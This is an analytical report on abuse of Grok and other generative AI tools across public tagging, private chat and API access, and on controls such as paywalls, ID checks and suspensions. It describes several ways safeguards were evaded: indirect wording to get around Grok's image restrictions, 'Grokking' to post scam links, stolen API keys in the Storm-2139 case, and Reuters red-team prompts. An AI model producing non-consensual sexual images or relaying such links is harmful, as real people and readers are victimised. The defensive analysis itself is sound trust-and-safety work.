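Most of the misuse that journalists covered in the early years of generative AI took little technical skill. This matters when comparing surfaces, because the few people with great technical skill could probably misuse a model on any of them. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited what the tools were built to do, such as imitating a voice or generating a picture. The rest were attacks on the models themselves, mostly by researchers demonstrating a weakness, and only two were real attacks on deployed systems.

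The nine-in-ten figure counts kinds of misuse, which only roughly indicate the skill involved. In one case, criminals used AI to impersonate several of an employee's colleagues on a video call and fraudulently obtained $25 million, which must have taken planning. Still, Marchal and colleagues judged that most cases needed minimal technical expertise. The true share of low-skill misuse may be smaller, because skilled attackers are better at staying out of the news.

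Newer evidence is consistent with this. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in online safety. In all five fields covered, including child safety and scams, participants thought generative AI was helping attackers by making harmful content easier to produce and increasing its scale and speed. They also expected defenders to benefit later. These are the opinions of invited experts, and the workshops did not count offenders.

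Grok provides more direct evidence, since plain requests worked in December 2025. Some skill has since become useful. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that by June 2026 users were getting around the restrictions on Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, by indirectly describing what they wanted. This takes some patience, which may deter someone acting on impulse, but no technical training.

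### Why being seen did not deter people

Public tagging scores very low on effort because the model, the photograph and the audience are all on one page. Its score for risk is harder to explain, because abuse surged even though every request appeared in public beside an account name, which should have deterred people.

Visibility deters offenders when observers can identify them and act on the offence, and when offenders expect them to do so, but these conditions were only weakly met on X.

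Account names often aren't people's real names. In a letter of 2 January 2026, India's IT ministry complained that users were creating fake accounts to make and share the images, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). Losing a fake account does little harm to the person behind it. X may hold a phone number or payment details that would identify that person, but other users can't see these details, and they don't deter a requester who never thinks about them.

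Sanctions came late, and few users could see them. A penalty does little to raise the perceived risk of offending if other users never hear about it. Fedorczyk's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* recounts that on 4 January, the day after Musk's warning, X said it would remove unlawful material, permanently suspend the accounts responsible and cooperate with the police where necessary. The surge had been under way for about a week by then. The clearest figures on enforcement come from India, where X acted after the ministry's letter. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026) cites government sources who said that X had blocked around 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts. Those figures may cover only Indian complaints, but they are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of images that Grok's account was posting each day. On 7 January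 an Indian official complained that X had described its action only in general terms.

Criminal law was also a weak deterrent, at least in the United Kingdom. Fedorczyk notes that sharing intimate images without consent had been a crime there since 2023, and that Parliament had passed a law in 2025 against creating sexually explicit deepfakes. But the government had not brought the newer law into force, and did not announce that it would until after the Grok scandal. With public tagging, Grok's account posted the images, so some requesters may have felt, rightly or wrongly, that they had not shared anything themselves.

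Under routine activity theory, everyone reading a thread is a potential guardian. But readers could only object or report. They couldn't delete Grok's reply or prevent the next request, and an objection could draw more attention to the picture. Reporting also seemed unlikely to work. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported some images on X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright but, over three weeks, removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

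The company was the only guardian with real power. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that its owner, Musk, first responded to the images by laughing and praised the jump in X's user growth. Under these conditions, visibility may have lowered the perceived risk, because a user considering making such images could see that many others had done so and still had their accounts.

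**The audience as a reward.** The people who might catch an offender can also be the people the offender wants to impress. How much this mattered is uncertain, because the audience for a typical Grok reply was small. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests to Grok on X, with its replies, from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

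That was months before the image surge, and pictures may reach more people than text. But 44 viewers are enough if they include the person pictured or the requester's friends. A small audience also reduces the requester's risk, since fewer strangers see the request and object. The reward seems high for someone who wants to humiliate a particular person in front of people who know them, and less certain for someone hoping for a large following.

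PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) describes a trend that began with famous people, including Musk's picture of himself, and quickly spread to others. It also relays a report that users were uploading photographs from outside X just to ask for a bikini version. Convenience alone doesn't explain this, since those users went to more trouble than they needed to, and they seem to have wanted to join in.

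Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their sample had asked Grok for something only once, which is consistent with people trying the feature because they see others use it. The sample would have missed many repeat requests, though, so the true share of one-time users was probably lower.

Public requests can tempt other users to make similar ones and show them how. Fontana and colleagues didn't publish raw conversations or detailed examples, to avoid showing readers which requests had succeeded. On X, anyone could read the request and see the result underneath. In a private chat, each user has to discover on their own which requests work or look for instructions.

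**Provocations and excuses.** Public tagging also makes an image editor available during arguments. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations between Grok and groups of users, found that people often call on the model as an authority in polarised debates. A user who is losing such a debate has an opponent's photographs and a tool for altering them on the same screen. Few users did this in early 2025. Bobek and colleagues classified 12.5% of requests as debate and only 0.4% as harassment. Later image features gave angry users many more ways to attack an opponent, but nobody has measured how many of the abusive edits began as quarrels.

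People could easily find excuses for taking part. PetaPixel reports that some defended the trend by pointing out that there were already plenty of "nudify" apps online. Others could tell themselves that everyone was doing it, or that Grok had made the picture.

Visibility did create risk for X itself, because outsiders could count the public images while the surge was still going on. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, an AI detection company, estimated roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, and that another researcher had catalogued almost 500 cases. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about the safety of its AI products.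 This kind of pressure affects a company over weeks or months and does much less to deter someone who is about to send a reply.

### Scammers who got Grok to repeat their links

A model that posts in public can be used to spread malicious links as well as sexual images. In September 2025, Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio, described "Grokking", the company's name for using Grok to spread such links. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) explains the method.

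X does not allow links in posts that advertisers pay to promote. Scammers got around this by promoting videos with adult content as bait and hiding a link in a part of the post that X apparently did not scan. They then tagged Grok in a reply and asked a question whose answer was the hidden link. Grok's reply displayed the link directly under a post that could have hundreds of thousands of views. The link could lead to fake human-verification tests or software that steals information.

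Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days. Each published hundreds or thousands of similar posts, apparently without a break, until X suspended it. Tal reported the problem to X and received unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers knew about it, according to Global Current News.

The scam takes more effort than a sexualised edit, because the scammers had to run many accounts and pay for promotion. They were committed offenders who seem to have accepted account suspensions as routine. Imitation and provocation had little to do with the scam, and a warning before each request would probably not have stopped them.

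The scammers wanted people to trust their link. Tal called Grok's account "system-trusted" and argued that its reply also improved the link's reputation with search engines. A link that would look suspicious from an unknown account looks like an answer when the platform's own assistant posts it. The method wouldn't work in a private chat, because only the scammer would see the reply.

The scammers succeeded because Grok could publish something they could not publish themselves in an advertisement. A designer can look for this kind of gap before launch by listing what the platform prohibits users from posting and checking whether the model will post it for them. Here, that would have meant applying the advertising rules to Grok's replies under promoted posts. Such a rule would not require anyone to work out the scammers' intentions or track their latest accounts.

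### What a control on public tagging could destroy

Most people who tag Grok have ordinary reasons, so stopping the model from answering public tags, though the simplest response, would also block many ordinary requests. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort the requests in their sample by purpose. Requests for information made up 36.6%, requests to check whether something was true 17.8%, and jokes 9.9%. The classifying model's labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well, but errors of that size would not change the overall pattern.

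Fact-checking is probably the most valuable of these uses. X already has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections that appear under a post once contributors who usually disagree rate them helpful, but it is slow and covers few posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Only 3.3% displayed a note, and those notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds.

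Fast answers can still be poor. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in that study named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. These findings are reasons to improve the answers or label them as uncertain, and they also mean that designers shouldn't assume every fact-check a control prevents would have been correct.

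Some benefits depend on the answer being public. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026), Caramancion compared 50 corrections that people made by calling on Grok with 50 they made directly, on topics including vaccines, climate change and election denial. According to a summary by Fontana and colleagues, the corrections that involved Grok drew fewer personal attacks. The sample is small, and people who choose to bring in Grok may already be more polite. But if the effect is real, a private answer would not produce it, because the user would still confront the other person alone.

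Switching off images in public replies would have disrupted far fewer conversations than ending public tagging. Only about 2.5% of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected in early 2026 included an image from Grok, so the other 97.5% would have been unaffected. Ending public tagging would have removed every conversation to prevent confirmed abuse in fewer than one in a thousand.

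How disruptive this is depends on when the operator acts. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok asked for an image, so the same switch would have affected far more people and far more abuse then. It would also have stopped harmless edits at either time. Bobek and colleagues' examples of requests include making a car black and redrawing a photograph as a cartoon.

### Private chat

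A private chat takes a little more effort than a public tag, because the user has to leave the thread, upload a photograph and publish any result separately. Only users who want an audience need to take that last step. For those who want the result for private use, a private chat offers as much reward as a public tag.

That extra step won't stop everyone. Dupré describes a lawsuit that three teenagers in Tennessee brought over Grok. It alleges that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual material of one of the teenagers. The material then circulated online. Abusers who know their target may already have a photograph and people to share the material with.

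Private chat has fewer provocations because nobody else is there to encourage the user, and the user doesn't see other people's requests. Some people will arrive angry or with an idea from elsewhere, but the chat adds little to that. The easiest excuse is that nobody will ever see the picture. It is harder to rebut than "everyone is doing it" because many users probably find it persuasive and it is sometimes true.

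An offender's risk of being caught depends almost entirely on the operator, which can keep a full record of what each account asked for and received. That record is better evidence than a bystander's screenshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten operations that the company disrupted using what it knew about its own users, including what was probably a job scam from Cambodia, comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and covert attempts at political influence. Organised campaigns like these leave repeated patterns, so they are easier to notice than a single user who uploads one photograph. The company also chose which cases to report, so they don't show how much misuse it missed.

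Deterrence depends more on how likely users think they are to be caught than on the quality of the records. A chat window feels private even when the operator reviews conversations, so users may perceive little risk while the real chance of detection is fairly high. An operator that reviews conversations could easily correct this by saying so when users upload a photograph.

Outsiders can do little to check what people generate on less public surfaces. The WIRED investigation that InternetUA summarises shows how such scrutiny tends to work. Months after xAI announced new restrictions, journalists found dozens of sexualised images and videos from Grok, some photorealistic and some showing celebrities. Some of the material became unavailable only after WIRED asked about it, and X removed some posts that broke its rules. The journalists could find this material because it was online, so they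 would have missed images that users kept to themselves or sent only to a classmate.

Moving a feature from public replies to private chat removes the audience, and with it much of the reward for misuse and most of the imitation. But it also hides misuse from the researchers, journalists and targets whose complaints pushed X to act.

### API access and the Storm-2139 case

In theory, API access seems the safest of the three. Setting up an account, key and software takes more effort than typing a reply. However, *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) points out that good documentation and AI coding assistants have made it quicker to build on these models. The key links every request to an account, and billing links the account to a means of payment, so a customer who plans to misuse the model has good reason to expect the operator can find them.

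API access raises the reward for misuse because software can send thousands of requests unattended, which matters far more to someone running a business than to someone with one target. In the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected, non-consensual intimate imagery served profit slightly more often than harassment, with 11 instances against 8. Provocation is low because there is no thread to react to. The developer of an image app can also excuse misuse by saying that the app's users choose the photographs.

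An API key works for anyone who has it, so traceability fails when the person using the key isn't the person who was given it. Microsoft's dispute with a group it calls Storm-2139 is one example of the consequences.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, gives the company's side of the case. Members of the group collected some customers' login credentials that had been exposed publicly online. They used these to enter the customers' accounts with generative AI services, including Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. They altered what the services would produce, then sold access along with detailed instructions. The buyers made sexual images, often of celebrities.

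Microsoft divides the group into creators, who built the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users, who generated the images. This division changes the score for effort, because only a few people need the skill to break into an account and get past its safeguards. For everyone who buys from them, the API becomes something like a private chat with weaker safeguards.

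Using a customer's credentials also makes the operator's records point to the wrong party. The requests in this case came through a real customer's account, so the obvious trail led to a business that had been careless with its credentials. Slides on the case hosted by NCSL, the American association of state legislatures, list those customers among the groups targeted, alongside the people in the images. An honest customer has one advantage as a guardian, because someone else's requests may show up on its bill. That helps only if the customer checks the bill, and the people in the images may be harmed long before then.

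Microsoft's terms of use and code of conduct had prohibited all of this. Developer rules like these bind the customers who accept them and can require those customers to protect their keys and police their own users. They do little to deter a thief who never agreed to them.

Microsoft instead sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. When the filings became public in January, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and began blaming one another. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Users of the group's channels also published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had also identified two people in the United States. It was preparing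 to refer members to law enforcement.

Microsoft regards this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. It shows that exposure frightened some members, which is more than Musk's warning seems to have achieved on X. But Microsoft gives no count of misuse before and after the lawsuit, and the people it named were mostly suppliers. One email to its lawyers claimed that a single access service had more than 3,500 users. If that unverified figure is roughly right, nearly all of the buyers faced no public consequences, and their perceived risk may have changed very little after the news coverage faded.

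A lawsuit across several countries is also a slow and expensive way to restore a link broken by a stolen key. Preventing the theft, or quickly noticing that a key is sending unfamiliar requests from unfamiliar places, would intervene much earlier in the crime script.

### The surfaces side by side

The scores below are judgements about one offence, the sexualisation of a real person's photograph. They describe public tagging as it was on X in late December 2025. Other offences would score differently. For the malicious links, public tagging took more effort and provocation hardly mattered, but the trust attached to Grok's account made the reward high. The provocation scores have the least evidence. API access has two columns because a stolen or resold key reverses the score for risk.

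| | Public tagging | Private chat | API, own account | API, stolen or resold key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort** | Low: the model, photograph and audience are on one page | Low to medium: the user uploads a photograph and publishes any result separately | Medium to high: the user needs billing, a key and software | High for those who steal keys and build tools; low for buyers |
| **Perceived risk** | Low: many witnesses, but few visible penalties | Low to medium: other users see nothing, though the operator can keep full records | High: the key and the bill lead to the account holder | Low: the records lead first to the key's rightful owner |
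| **Reward** | High for humiliation and attention | High for private use; low for attention until the user posts the image | High for anyone selling images in bulk; otherwise similar to private chat | High: income for sellers, fewer restrictions for buyers |
| **Provocation** | Medium to high: quarrels and other people's requests are in view | Low | Low | Low |
| **Excuse** | High: "everyone is doing it", "Grok made it" | Medium: "nobody will see it" | Medium: "my users chose the pictures" | Low for those who steal keys; medium for buyers, who may not ask where the access came from |

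## Limiting who can make requests: payment, identity, rate limits and suspension

An access control limits who may use a model, or how often, before anyone looks at what they ask for. It is easy to run because the operator checks an account instead of judging whether a photograph shows a real person or whether an edit sexualises them. But an abuser whose account passes the check can then ask for anything the model will produce.

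Requiring payment adds a little effort, and the card details raise an offender's risk of being caught. An identity check takes some effort once, but it mainly affects that risk. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given period, which slows bulk misuse but barely changes the risk unless somebody reviews the accounts that keep reaching the cap. Suspension removes a known offender and may deter others who hear about it.

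How well these measures work depends on how hard it is to get another account. If that takes a minute, a suspended offender can return in a minute, and a user can get around a limit of ten images a day by opening more accounts. An operator can make new accounts less useful without collecting any personal information, for example by requiring an account to be a month old before it can edit photographs. That wouldn't stop people who already use the network every day, but it would slow down anyone returning after a ban.

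### X's paywall and the routes it left free

X put Grok's image features behind a paywall overnight on 8–9 January 2026. CNN reported that when a user without a subscription tagged Grok and asked for a picture, Grok replied, "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers," and linked to the sign-up page. The subscription cost $8 a month in the United States and €9.44 in Germany. X gave no explanation for the change. Heise online's *Scandal over sexualized deepfakes* initially took it to mean that people who did not pay could no longer use Grok on X to undress anyone.

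By midday, users had shown that this was wrong. TechSpot and CNN between them list four routes that stayed free:

- the "Edit image" button on X's website;
- the same feature in X's mobile app;
- Grok's separate website;
- Grok's separate app.

The paywall covered only one of at least five ways to reach Grok's image tools. Non-subscribers could still make a sexualised picture with about as much effort as before, but Grok would no longer post it in the thread for them. TechSpot guessed that X wanted a quick way to get the edits out of the public feed. If so, X was partly using the paywall to control where pictures appeared, but only for people who hadn't paid.

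That took away the ready-made audience but did almost nothing to stop users who wanted a picture to keep. Two of the free routes, Grok's website and app, were also the least restricted. In an update on 20 January, AI Forensics reported that both would produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. Two days later, Conger and colleagues reported that people could still use them to make sexual content in private.

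### How much the paywall reduced

Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted, but they give no total for the days that followed. The only hourly figures come from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the surge. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these made up 85% of the images she counted from Grok's account. *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, a short news summary from The Gentle Light, reports that Oh later counted roughly 1,500 an hour, about 60% of the account's images, but it does not say where it got the number.

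If both of Oh's counts are right, sexualised images fell by more than three-quarters. But Oh probably captured only part of the output, because the first count works out at about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, compared with about 20,000 an hour for the Times total over its nine days. The ratio between Oh's two counts is therefore more useful than either number, provided Oh used the same method both times.

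Payment also probably doesn't explain the whole fall. A fee changes who makes requests, so it should probably affect the number of images more than their content, but the content changed a lot. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images in late December and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January, which it took as a sign that X had added other safeguards. The paywall alone could have caused some of that change if the people asking for bikini pictures as a joke were the first to give up, and the trend may have been fading anyway.

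All the abuse that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March came after the paywall began, so the 839 users responsible should have been paying subscribers, although the researchers did not check. If they were, having payment details on file did not stop them.

### The arguments over charging

The main argument for the paywall is that it deters casual users. Most X users had no subscription, and someone who sees a joke in a thread and wants to copy it will often not pay $8 to do so. Subscribers had given X their card details, which in theory made them easier to identify. Even Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity and one of the paywall's harshest critics, accepted that it might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make abusers easier to trace.

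Refuge nevertheless called the change "the monetisation of abuse", and the British prime minister's spokesperson said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". These objections are mainly moral, but selling access to a feature also creates a practical problem, because the company loses revenue each time it suspends a subscriber or makes the feature less permissive. Lefkowitz, cited by Fontana and colleagues, audited 43 incidents involving Grok and similarly argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

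Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts turning photographs from her profile into explicit images were already verified, a status that X sells with its subscription. She said some of the images depicted her as a minor. For those verified users, the paywall added no effort and gave X no new information. Her report does not show what share of all abusers already paid, and the targets of a well-known dispute may attract unusually persistent abusers. Before introducing a fee, an operator can count how many of the accounts it has already caught are paying customers.

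The claim about tracing also has weak points. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. He added that tracing helps only after someone has made the image. St. Clair thought tracing left victims to report the abuse and the police to track people down. Refuge pointed out that few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction.

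A monthly subscription makes the first abusive request more expensive, but every later request that month is free. At the pace of the nine most active requesters in the Fontana study, an $8 subscription works out to around 30 cents per confirmed case. A small charge for each picture would keep some friction for repeat users, but everyone else would also have to pay for each harmless edit.

### Midjourney's free trials

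The image generator Midjourney stopped offering free trials in March 2023, shortly after fake pictures of Donald Trump under arrest and of the Pope in a puffer jacket had spread widely. Its founder, David Holz, said the company was not using payment to prevent deepfakes, though the timing can suggest that it was.

PetaPixel's *Midjourney Ends Free Trials After Fake AI Images go Viral* (2023) quotes Holz's announcement of 28 March, in which he blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". He then told Gizmodo that by abuse he meant huge numbers of people opening throwaway accounts to get more free images during a temporary shortage of processors, which disrupted the service for paying customers. Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza* also reports him saying that the latest political fakes seemed to come from version 5 of the model. Only paying users could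 use version 5, and free trials used the older version 4.

If Holz was right, the people who made the famous fakes already had paid plans, which cost between $10 and $60 a month, so ending free trials could not have stopped them. It may still have reduced less noticeable misuse by trial users, but Midjourney published no figures on that.

Midjourney briefly turned its free trials back on, requiring an active email address for each new account, but turned them off again a day after the first announcement because people got round the rule. Email addresses are free, so the rule added only a minute or two of work for each extra account. People did that work for a few free pictures, and a banned user who wants to go on harassing someone has a stronger motive. Midjourney later announced that it was turning free trials back on until the end of the weekend to celebrate the launch of version 5.1,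 so it did not treat the closure as a lasting safety measure.

### Identity checks

A government document is much harder to replace than an email address. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, an identity check for customers of its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes it as a way to unlock advanced models and other capabilities.

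OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a person to present an original, physical document such as a passport, and may also require a selfie. OpenAI does not accept scans, screenshots or digital driving licences. A business may have to supply its legal name, address and registration number, which OpenAI can compare with official records. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, so the check protects only particular models and features.

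Limiting each person to one verified account or organisation is the most useful rule for preventing repeat abuse. Someone who loses a verified account can't get another with a new email address or a prepaid card. They would have to persuade someone else to verify an account for them, or steal a key from a verified customer, as Storm-2139 did. The check covers only developers, not the people who use their apps.

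Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, applies checks to some individual users as well as to businesses. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. Users show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps both, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as during an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train its models on this data.

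Anthropic has described the scope of these checks in different ways. In June 2026, a spokesperson said a new identity clause in its privacy policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). These users could show identification to appeal and avoid suspension. The help page describes a broader scope, saying users might be asked for identification when they open certain capabilities or during routine checks. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will have to verify their identity.

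Neither company's statement includes figures on misuse before and after the checks, so the argument for the checks rests on how they work. They connect an account to one person and make a ban harder to escape. That should deter people who have something to lose and who think about leaving a record before they act.

### Rate limits

The daily limits that Bloomberg mentions were already in place during the surge and did not prevent it. They may have been too generous, but a stricter cap would probably not have helped much, because one picture is enough to humiliate someone. In Bouchaud's sample from late December, users averaged fewer than three images each over eight days. The sample missed many requests, so the real average was higher, but the surge still seems to have come mostly from a great many people who each asked for a few pictures.

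Rate limits suit APIs better because a cap reduces the income of anyone selling sexualised images in bulk. A cap also limits the damage from a stolen key.

For public tagging, the operator could cap how many times Grok will edit the same photograph, or how many pictures it will post in one thread. This would slow down a crowd that gathers under one photograph, where each person may ask only once and stay well within a personal limit. It would sometimes stop harmless fun with a popular picture, and users could evade it by uploading the photograph again unless X also recognised copies. Nobody seems to have tested such a cap on X.

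### Suspending people who do it again

Suspension could have prevented at most 45% of the cases in the Fontana study. That figure counts all 857 cases from repeat requesters except the 170 that were a requester's first. It assumes that X detects every case immediately and that nobody returns with another account. The table relaxes these assumptions. In its last two rows, each case has the same independent chance of getting the user suspended before their next case. The study does not give the exact number of cases for each user, so those rows show the lowest average result consistent with its totals.

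| Suspension rule | Cases prevented | Share of all 1,526 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first case, with perfect detection and no new accounts | 687 | 45% |
| After the second case, with perfect detection and no new accounts | 517 | 34% |
| After the first case, but only for the nine most active users | 300 | 20% |
| After the first detected case, when X detects half of all cases | At least 549 | 36% |
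| After the first detected case, when X detects one case in ten | At least 285 | 19% |

The second row also shows the result if every suspended repeat requester returned once, offended again and then stayed away. Poor detection weakens the result less than one might expect, because X has many chances to catch the heaviest users. Much of the benefit comes from nine people, whom a moderator could deal with in an afternoon.

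Suspension might prevent more than 45%, because the sample undercounts repeat requests by the same user. If the researchers had captured one in ten of Grok's public conversations, a user who made ten abusive requests would most often appear in the data once or not at all. About six in ten of those who did appear would seem to have made only one request. The fraction the researchers actually captured is unknown, so they can't reliably correct for the undercount.

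False accusations are the main obstacle to suspending users automatically. The model that Fontana and colleagues used flagged 2,643 conversations, but their reviewer did not consider 1,117 of them abuse. An operator that suspended users based only on a similar model's flags would wrongly punish many of them. It could have a person review each case first, or choose a milder penalty. Removing only the ability to request images would prevent the same repeat cases on that surface as suspension, and a wrongly accused user would keep their account, contacts and messages. People who lose access might move to another tool, which is called displacement.

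### What lawful users pay

A fee or identity check that applies to everyone mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Among people who asked Grok for an image in the Fontana data, those with no confirmed case of abuse outnumbered those with one by about 23 to 1.

The most visible drawback of these limits is the price, since eight dollars a month is too much for some people, particularly in poorer countries. X's paywall at least covered only images, so users could still ask Grok factual questions for free.

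Identity checks cost less money but intrude more on privacy. According to SC Media, Anthropic's policy allows it to ask for a template of the user's facial geometry, which, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak. Users have also criticised Persona, an identity-verification contractor, for how long it keeps data and for its links to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office considers the concentration of identity data at such contractors a systemic concern. A breach would be most dangerous for people who use a pseudonym for safety, including some victims of abuse.

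Some lawful users can't pass an identity check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked whether a Russian passport would rule someone out wherever they lived, and another complained that Persona explains little about which countries it supports. A developer posting there as ryanlldridge submitted a screenshot instead of a photo of the physical document, and OpenAI's system rejected it without offering a second attempt.

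An operator can avoid most of these drawbacks by asking for identification only after it has flagged an account, as Anthropic's spokesperson described. Most users then never have to show a passport, and a wrongly flagged user has a way to regain access. However, the check comes too late to prevent anyone's first offence.

An operator that uses any of these controls needs to tell people what it has done to their access and let them challenge the decision. St. Clair told Nolan that after she complained about the images of her, X removed her verified status without notice and did not refund her subscription.

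## Limiting what can be requested, and about whom

Content controls apply the same limits on requests to every user, including subscribers, new accounts and people who have never misused the model, whereas payment checks and suspensions depend on who is asking. Content controls can therefore prevent first offences, which suspensions come too late to stop. However, a reviewer, usually another AI model, has to decide within seconds whether a picture shows a real person, whether the edit sexualises them and whether they agreed to it.

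### What X restricted on 14 January

Five days after the paywall, X announced two rules, both quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). For the first, X said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This rule applied to all users, including paying subscribers.

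The second rule covered generated pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. X said it would geoblock these, which means refusing requests based on the country a user seems to be in. The geoblock applied to both the Grok account and "Grok in X", the assistant built into the network, but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

Neither rule mentions Grok's separate website and app. The editing rule names only the Grok account. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the measures did not apply to people using the built-in assistant. That report fits the wording of the editing rule but not the wording of the geoblock.

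Geoblocking lets a company obey different laws in different countries, but it works poorly for public tagging because it depends on where the requester is, while the harm happens where the target and her friends are. Someone in a country with no relevant law can still sexualise a photograph of a woman in a country that has one, and Grok's reply appears in a thread she can read. Many people also have software that makes them appear to be in another country.

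A company can lift a geoblock as quickly as it imposed it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, raises this problem with sites that block all British visitors. Ofcom can start the court process for its strongest powers only while a breach continues, so a site can avoid that process by geoblocking the United Kingdom and later reopen. The letter suggests letting Ofcom apply for an order pre-emptively.

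### What testers found afterwards

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports the most informative test. Nine reporters posed as abusers and uploaded photographs to Grok. *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, from dev.ua, identifies them as six men and three women. The reporters told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edits and who were timid, self-conscious about their bodies or survivors of abuse.

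According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the reporters' first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said outright that the person was vulnerable or that the picture would humiliate them. In a second round five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, chance alone could explain the drop.

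These percentages don't show how often Grok complied with ordinary users, because the reporters chose the prompts. Those prompts should have been easy to refuse, because they said the target hadn't consented. Real abusers rarely say so, so a model could pass this test and still miss most abuse.

Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts and warned the reporters about non-consensual content, so refusal was technically possible at the time. The test did not measure how many harmless edits those systems also refuse.

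The restrictions seem to have worked much better in public than in private. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a version of the Reuters report, notes that Grok's public account no longer produced as many images, while dev.ua says that the chatbot ignored the limits in private conversations. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January. AI Forensics had found far less of this on the public account at about that time, so the explicit material may have come mainly from Grok's own website and app. The problem did continue in public, since all of Fontana and colleagues' cases date from after the restrictions.

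### Why keyword rules miss so much

A keyword rule blocks any request that contains a forbidden word. It is fast, cheap to run and easy to explain, and it would probably have caught a good deal of the abuse in December 2025, when plainly worded requests worked. However, it checks only the words of a request, which are only part of the abuse.

Whether an edit should be allowed can also depend on whose photograph it is and what the user has already asked for. Small changes to clothing, pose and setting might each be acceptable in a fashion magazine, but together they can produce a picture that nobody would have allowed as a single edit. People can also describe a thing without naming it, in any language.

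Users may also learn which words a rule covers, and this could be why so few of the later cases in the Fontana study involved swimwear.

Keyword rules also block legitimate requests. A rule against "bikini" blocks a shop that wants to change the colour of a bikini it sells and a history teacher who wants a map of Bikini Atoll. Adding words to the list catches more abuse but also blocks more requests like these.

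### Checking the conversation and the finished picture

A conversation-level check uses the original photograph and every request so far to measure how much the edits have changed the picture overall. In a public thread, it should track edits by photograph rather than by account, because several people can each ask for one small change to the same picture. The check intrudes little on privacy there because the thread is already public, but in a private chat it means analysing a conversation the user may have thought nobody would see.

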